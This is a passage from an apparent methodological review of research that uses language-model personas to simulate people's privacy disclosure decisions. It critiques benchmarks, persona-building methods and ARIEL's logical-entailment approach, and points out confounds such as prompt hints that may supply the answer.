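When a simulated effect is already in the same direction as the human one, a gain of 3.05 points means the ratio between the two disclosure rates grew by about a third. For example, disclosure with the cue might rise from 50% to 66% while disclosure without it stays at 40%. This is an improvement if the human rate with the cue is 60%, but an overshoot if it is 50%, and the benchmark's behaviour formula raises the score equally in both cases.

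The score can rise while the response to the cue shrinks. Suppose 21% of simulated users admit to shoplifting when a banner says that most people have done so, and 15% when it says that few have. The ratio of these rates is 1.4, and the score is 53.7. If the advice lowered the rates to 10% and 5%, the ratio would rise to 2 and the score to 57.5, but the gap between the rates would narrow from 6 percentage points to 5.

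These figures are invented, but simulated users given the advice withheld the truth about shoplifting more often (90 times out of 100 instead of 79), even though far more of their rationales mentioned benefits. The 95% interval for that 11-point rise runs from about 1 to 21 points, so the true change may have been small. Still, there is no sign that mentioning benefits made the simulated users more open. Li and colleagues read the new rationales as a shift from blanket rules to weighing the situation. That may be right, but a model can weigh a situation and still refuse every time. They do not report the advice's effect on the sign-up page, where the evidence for global distrust is clearest.

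The advice also assumes that people are reassured by pages that look familiar and trustworthy, which is sometimes wrong. The assumption fits the policy link, which makes a page look more familiar and trustworthy, but not the casual survey. That survey, a quiz with a cartoon devil, would strike many people as slightly off, yet students confessed more on it than on the professional page. A model that followed the advice closely could therefore reverse the cue's effect. Results for the individual tests would show whether this happened, but Li and colleagues report only averages for the advice.

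Attitude scores may have fallen because the advice made simulated users less idealistic than real respondents, who tend to give the idealistic answer to attitude questions whatever they do later. One questionnaire asks whether people are extremely motivated to take every step needed to keep their data and accounts safe. A simulated user who answered 5 out of 5 under the standard prompt answered 3 with the advice, because it now balanced security against convenience. In one model, the number of answers mentioning convenience rose from 2 to 75 out of 209.

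A researcher could use the standard prompt for questionnaires and add the advice only for decisions. But the study would then be useless for measuring the gap between concern and behaviour, because changing the prompt would create part of that gap.

### Why theory prompts did not help predict individuals

In PrivacySIM, Flemings and Annavaram added a description of one of three theories to the prompt: the privacy calculus, bounded rationality, or protection motivation theory, in which people weigh how serious a threat is and how well they could cope with it. None of the theories meaningfully improved the results. With personas that included experience and attitudes, Gemini 3 Flash matched 40.27% of people's answers under the standard prompt and between 39.95% and 40.28% with the theories. Gemma 4 31B did slightly worse with all three, dropping from 39.04% to between 37.67% and 38.31%.

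This doesn't contradict the gains in SP-ABCBench, because a prompt can repair a cue effect without identifying who responds to the cue. Suppose 40% of people disclose on one page and 60% on another, while half of the simulated users disclose on each. If the model in effect picks who discloses at random, it matches 50% of people's decisions. A better prompt might produce the correct rates of 40% and 60% but still pick at random. The cue effect would then rise from zero to the correct 20 points, but accuracy would rise only to 52%. A half-repaired effect, with rates of 45% and 55%, would raise accuracy only to 51%.

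The studies also used different models, questions and starting prompts. PrivacySIM's standard prompt already instructs the model to use whichever parts of the profile matter most in the scenario, so it may already provide some of the benefit of the theories.

Alternatively, the SP-ABCBench gains may come partly from inflated ratios, which would not help a model match individual answers. Using both kinds of prompt to simulate the same people, while varying a cue, would distinguish between these explanations.

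Fawaz and colleagues wrote personas from people's survey answers using either a plain template or one based on a theory, and the average results were nearly the same. For smart-assistant sharing, the plain template worked best for 38% of people, bounded rationality for 24% and the privacy calculus for 23%. Choosing the best template for each person, using a few answers set aside from the rest, improved accuracy in some datasets when the personas were based on attitudes. But some of these apparent differences between people may be noise, and the four templates contain much the same information because they describe the same answers.

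### Biographies that may contain the answer

Scenario-primed personas had the highest average behaviour score, but the model that writes them gets a hint about the test. Li and colleagues print the hints used for the questionnaires. For a survey on internet privacy, the model had to describe each simulated user's trust in online companies, perception of risk and intention to disclose information, all of which the survey then measured. For another survey, the model had to cover "General Caution and Protective Habits", and nearly all the simulated users then gave the most protective answer about shredding documents.

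Li and colleagues do not print the hints for the behaviour tests. They describe them as tendencies suited to one of ten families of scenarios, so the two versions of the sign-up page probably shared a hint. If so, the writing model had no information about which simulated users would see the policy link, but it could still have invented a rule, such as that Marcus trusts sites with a visible privacy policy. If many biographies contained such a rule, the 79-point effect of the link measures the writing model's assumptions about policy links.

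It is fair to include such rules in a description of a person when they come from data about people, since real people have them too. Here, a model generated both the rule and the number of people who would have it. The hint can mislead as well as help, since the survey run that reversed the effect of the page design also used scenario-primed personas.

Theory-informed prompting raised behaviour scores for every other kind of persona but changed those of scenario-primed personas by an average of only −0.08. This suggests that the biographies of scenario-primed personas had already settled their decisions, but the evidence is weak because gains on some tests and losses on others could produce the same average.

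A direct test is to give only the biographies to readers who have not seen the pages and ask whether each person would enter real details on a sign-up page, first without a policy link and then with one. If the readers' predictions reproduce most of the 79-point effect, the biographies already imply how the personas will respond to the link.

The researcher then varies what the writer knows by using three hints, each of which produces one set of biographies. The first hint is about sign-up pages but does not mention the link, the second is a question about how the person reacts to privacy policies, and the third is a suggestion that such policies make people suspicious. Simulated users with each set then see the page without the link, the page with it, and a page with another cue that no hint mentioned, such as a promise not to send marketing emails. The table gives invented cue effects for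 two possible results.

| Hint to the writer | Policy link, if the hint supplies the answer | Marketing promise, if the hint supplies the answer | Policy link, if the hint helps the model attend to the page | Marketing promise, if the hint helps the model attend to the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up pages in general | 2 points | 1 point | 18 points | 11 points |
| Reaction to privacy policies | 75 points | 2 points | 22 points | 12 points |
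| Privacy policies cause suspicion | −60 points | 1 point | 15 points | 10 points |

If the link has an effect only when the hint mentions privacy policies, and the effect changes direction with the hint, the experiment mostly measures the hint. If simulated users also respond to the promise that the hint doesn't mention, describing the setting has probably made them more attentive to the page. The researcher would still need human results for both cues to know whether the simulated responses were the right size.

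Even if the hint is harmless, the biography changes with the scenario, so the researcher cannot follow one simulated person from a sign-up page to a survey to a coupon offer. A persona that worked across all three would need to contain many beliefs, and the model would need to use only some of them at a time.

### Selecting the beliefs that matter

PrivacyReasoner, built by Tu and colleagues, simulates commenters on the technology forum Hacker News. A language model first reads a user's old comments and extracts short statements about the person's privacy experiences, awareness, personality, demographics and culture. One such statement was that the user objected to presenting restricted internet access as an adequate substitute for the open internet. When a new topic comes up, the model picks and ranks the statements that seem relevant and writes a comment from them.

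A second model labels the real and simulated comments with any of 14 privacy concerns, such as invasive monitoring or lack of informed consent. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on 100 comments. The main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 concerns. Each F1 score combines recall (the share of real mentions that the simulation reproduced) with precision (the share of simulated mentions that were correct). A perfect simulation would score 1.

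| What the model used | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.319 | 0.335 |
| One of five fixed privacy personas | 0.401 | 0.403 |
| A summary of the extracted beliefs | 0.410 | 0.433 |
| Beliefs extracted without the five categories | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Similar past comments | 0.498 | 0.449 |
| Beliefs selected for the topic (full system) | 0.533 | 0.473 |

The fixed personas resemble the descriptions that may cause global distrust. One describes a technically skilled person who is "skeptical of corporate data practices" in general. On a separate set of interviews, the model scored 0.409 with the fixed personas, no better than the 0.413 it scored with no information about the person. The full system scored 0.469.

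The full system has much more information about each user than the fixed personas do, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of selecting beliefs. The summary is a fairer comparison because it starts from the same extracted beliefs. Selecting beliefs instead of summarising them raised the score from 0.433 to 0.473. Each score is an average of three runs, and variation between runs would not easily explain the gap. The lead of 0.024 over retrieving similar past comments is less certain.

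Summarising also discards detail, so part of the benefit may come from keeping the beliefs separate. A control that selects the same number of beliefs at random would test whether relevance to the topic contributes to the benefit.

A larger problem is that PrivacyReasoner predicts complaints, and people often complain about a practice and then accept it. Someone can write an angry comment about Apple scanning photos and keep their iPhone. Tu and colleagues do not measure what anyone disclosed. The commenters are also unusually interested in technology.

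Selecting relevant beliefs might not help on a sign-up page either. A request for a real name makes the belief "I guard my personal information" relevant whether or not the page has a policy link. If the model selected that belief both with and without the link, and nothing about when the person trusts a site, the simulated user could still give false details every time. Researchers can check this quickly by comparing the beliefs selected for the two pages before asking for any decisions. If the beliefs are the same, they don't reflect the difference between the pages, though the link may still affect the model's decision.

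### Personas built from earlier decisions

Selection can only use beliefs the persona contains, so it helps if the persona records when a person shares information as well as when they refuse. Fawaz and colleagues built Narriva to extract such patterns from survey answers. One model writes five candidate personas from part of a person's answers. Another model uses each candidate to predict those same answers, and the system keeps the most accurate candidate. A model then lists the errors in that candidate's predictions, and the first model writes five corrected versions. Most of the improvement comes within two rounds. The system then uses the final persona to predict answers that were not used to write it.

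The resulting personas can include the exceptions that a short invented biography leaves out. One describes a person who accepts sharing a device's status only with a partner and children. Another describes someone who accepts sharing only with a right to review or delete the data.

Fawaz and colleagues compared personas built from earlier decisions with personas built from general attitudes. The decisions were answers to survey questions, such as whether it would be acceptable for a smart assistant to share someone's data with a particular recipient.

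| Decisions to predict | Source of the persona | Average number of answers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-assistant sharing | Earlier decisions | 116 | 87% |
| Smart-assistant sharing | Attitudes | 16 | 67% |
| Sharing biometric data | Earlier decisions | 12 | 63% |
| Sharing biometric data | Attitudes | 62 | 50% |

For smart assistants, the personas built from decisions used about seven times as many answers as those built from attitudes, so the 20-point gap does not show that decisions are more informative. The biometric data is better evidence, because there the attitude personas had about five times as many answers and still did worse.

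But the earlier decisions also resembled the ones to be predicted much more closely. Someone's willingness to share a fingerprint is a good guide to their willingness to share an iris scan, but it may be of little use in predicting whether they would give a real name to an online shop. A fairer experiment would use equal numbers of answers and predict decisions about an unfamiliar kind of data or recipient.

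Global distrust is also compatible with high accuracy. Of 54 people asked whether an assistant could share a person's thermostat history with an entertainment service that recites *Star Wars* quotes, 47 found this unacceptable. Narriva predicted 50 of the 54 answers correctly, but a simulated user who refused everything would have got 47 right.

The errors were larger where people had a reason to share. Narriva correctly predicted 41 of 58 answers about whether a health and fitness service could receive a person's sleeping hours. The published similarity score for this question implies that the predicted acceptance rate was off by about 25 percentage points, so most of the 17 errors must have gone in the same direction. Fawaz and colleagues do not say whether the simulated users were too cautious or too trusting.

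A persona built from real answers can still express a blanket rule. In one persona, the person had a "Zero-Trust Heuristic" towards large organisations and would refuse social media even if it were the only way to contact a friend. The person's actual answers were more mixed and included posting online under a real name. This persona predicted only half of the answers it was tested on. The prediction prompt may make the problem worse, because it tells the model to answer "strictly" from the persona and follow its logic.

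### Choosing the most accurate personas

Fawaz and colleagues suggest collecting validated personas into a synthetic panel that designers could use to test surveys or interface versions. In their experiments on transferring personas between surveys, they selected those that had performed well. Selecting this way seems sensible, but it could remove personas representing people who respond to cues.

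The researchers compared the 60 most accurate and 60 least accurate personas from each of five datasets to find out what made people predictable. Predictable people tended to follow categorical rules, such as always sharing with family or never sharing location. Unpredictable people gave neutral answers or made choices that seemed to conflict. One was willing to share fingerprints despite seeing a high risk, but unwilling to share a voice print despite seeing that it would be useful.

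Choosing personas by accuracy would fill a panel with rule-followers and weaken its response to cues, though this is an inference that Fawaz and colleagues did not test. Suppose a cue raises disclosure from 40% to 60% because 20% of people respond to it and the other 80% never change their decision. If 60% of the unresponsive people's personas pass an accuracy threshold but only 20% of the responsive people's do, the panel keeps 48 unresponsive and 4 responsive personas out of every 100. The cue's effect then falls from 20 points to about 8, even if every persona in the panel is accurate.

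The loss would depend on the cue. A person who always shares with family and never with companies follows a rule but still responds strongly to who is asking. The panel would probably keep such people, so it would still show the effect of changing the recipient. It would be more likely to lose people influenced by cues they seldom state as rules, such as a page's appearance or what others have admitted.

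One result suggests that selection need not distort a panel's overall answers. Personas built from decisions in a 2019 American survey reproduced the distribution of answers in a 2023 survey about as well as personas built from the 2023 survey itself, with similarity scores of 0.782 and 0.780 out of 1. Personas from 2014 scored 0.676. But these scores do not measure how answers change with a cue. A designer could reduce the risk by keeping the less predictable personas, or by checking that the panel reproduces a known cue effect before and after selection.

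### Deriving new decisions by logic

Another approach relies less on the model to infer new decisions from old ones. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIEL, a system for personal assistants that must decide whether to share a user's data. ARIEL checks whether an earlier decision logically requires the same decision now.

Suppose a user has let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, and the bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. Approving the more sensitive request entails approving the less sensitive one. In the notation of Flemings and colleagues, with R for a request and l for the user's judgment of it, the system checks whether

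(Rᵢ, lᵢ) ⟹ (R, lᵢ)

where Rᵢ is an earlier request and R is the new one. Each request has five parts: the type of data, whose data it is, who sends it, who receives it, and the purpose or condition of sharing. A language model arranges such things as data types into levels, for instance from less to more sensitive, and places both requests on them. Fixed rules then determine whether the earlier judgment carries over. If no earlier judgment does, the assistant asks the user.

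This design limits how far a refusal can spread. Refusing to give an advertiser one's location does not entail refusing a navigation app, so the first refusal gives the system no grounds for the second. Tests on smart-home and educational data compared ARIEL with a model that saw the earlier decisions as examples. ARIEL cut the F1 error (the distance from a perfect score of 1) by up to 40.6% on requests that users would approve, which are the ones a distrustful model gets wrong. A cut of that size would raise a score of 0.80 to about 0.88. The method still worked with as few as 20 earlier decisions.

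Moving the method from assistants to simulated studies would be difficult. A simulated user made from census facts has no earlier decisions, and there is no real person to ask when logic can't determine a decision. This would happen often on the sign-up page. If a policy link makes a request safer, people who give real details without the link should also give them with it, but a refusal without the link doesn't determine what someone would do with it. When 40% of people disclose without the link, logic alone allows any rate from 40% to 100% with it, so the cue effect could be anything from 0 to 60 percentage points.

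People also break the rules the logic relies on. In *Misplaced Confidences*, the share of intrusive questions students answered fell by 19 percentage points when a random draw halved the chance of publication. By this logic, anyone willing to answer at the higher risk should also answer at the lower one. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 19 of every 100 answers broke that rule. An assistant might serve its user well by being more consistent than the user is, but a simulation that made these decisions consistent would not reproduce the effect the experiment found.

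Researchers who have people's earlier answers could derive the decisions that follow logically from them. For the cases that logic cannot settle, they could ask the participants themselves instead of letting a model guess.
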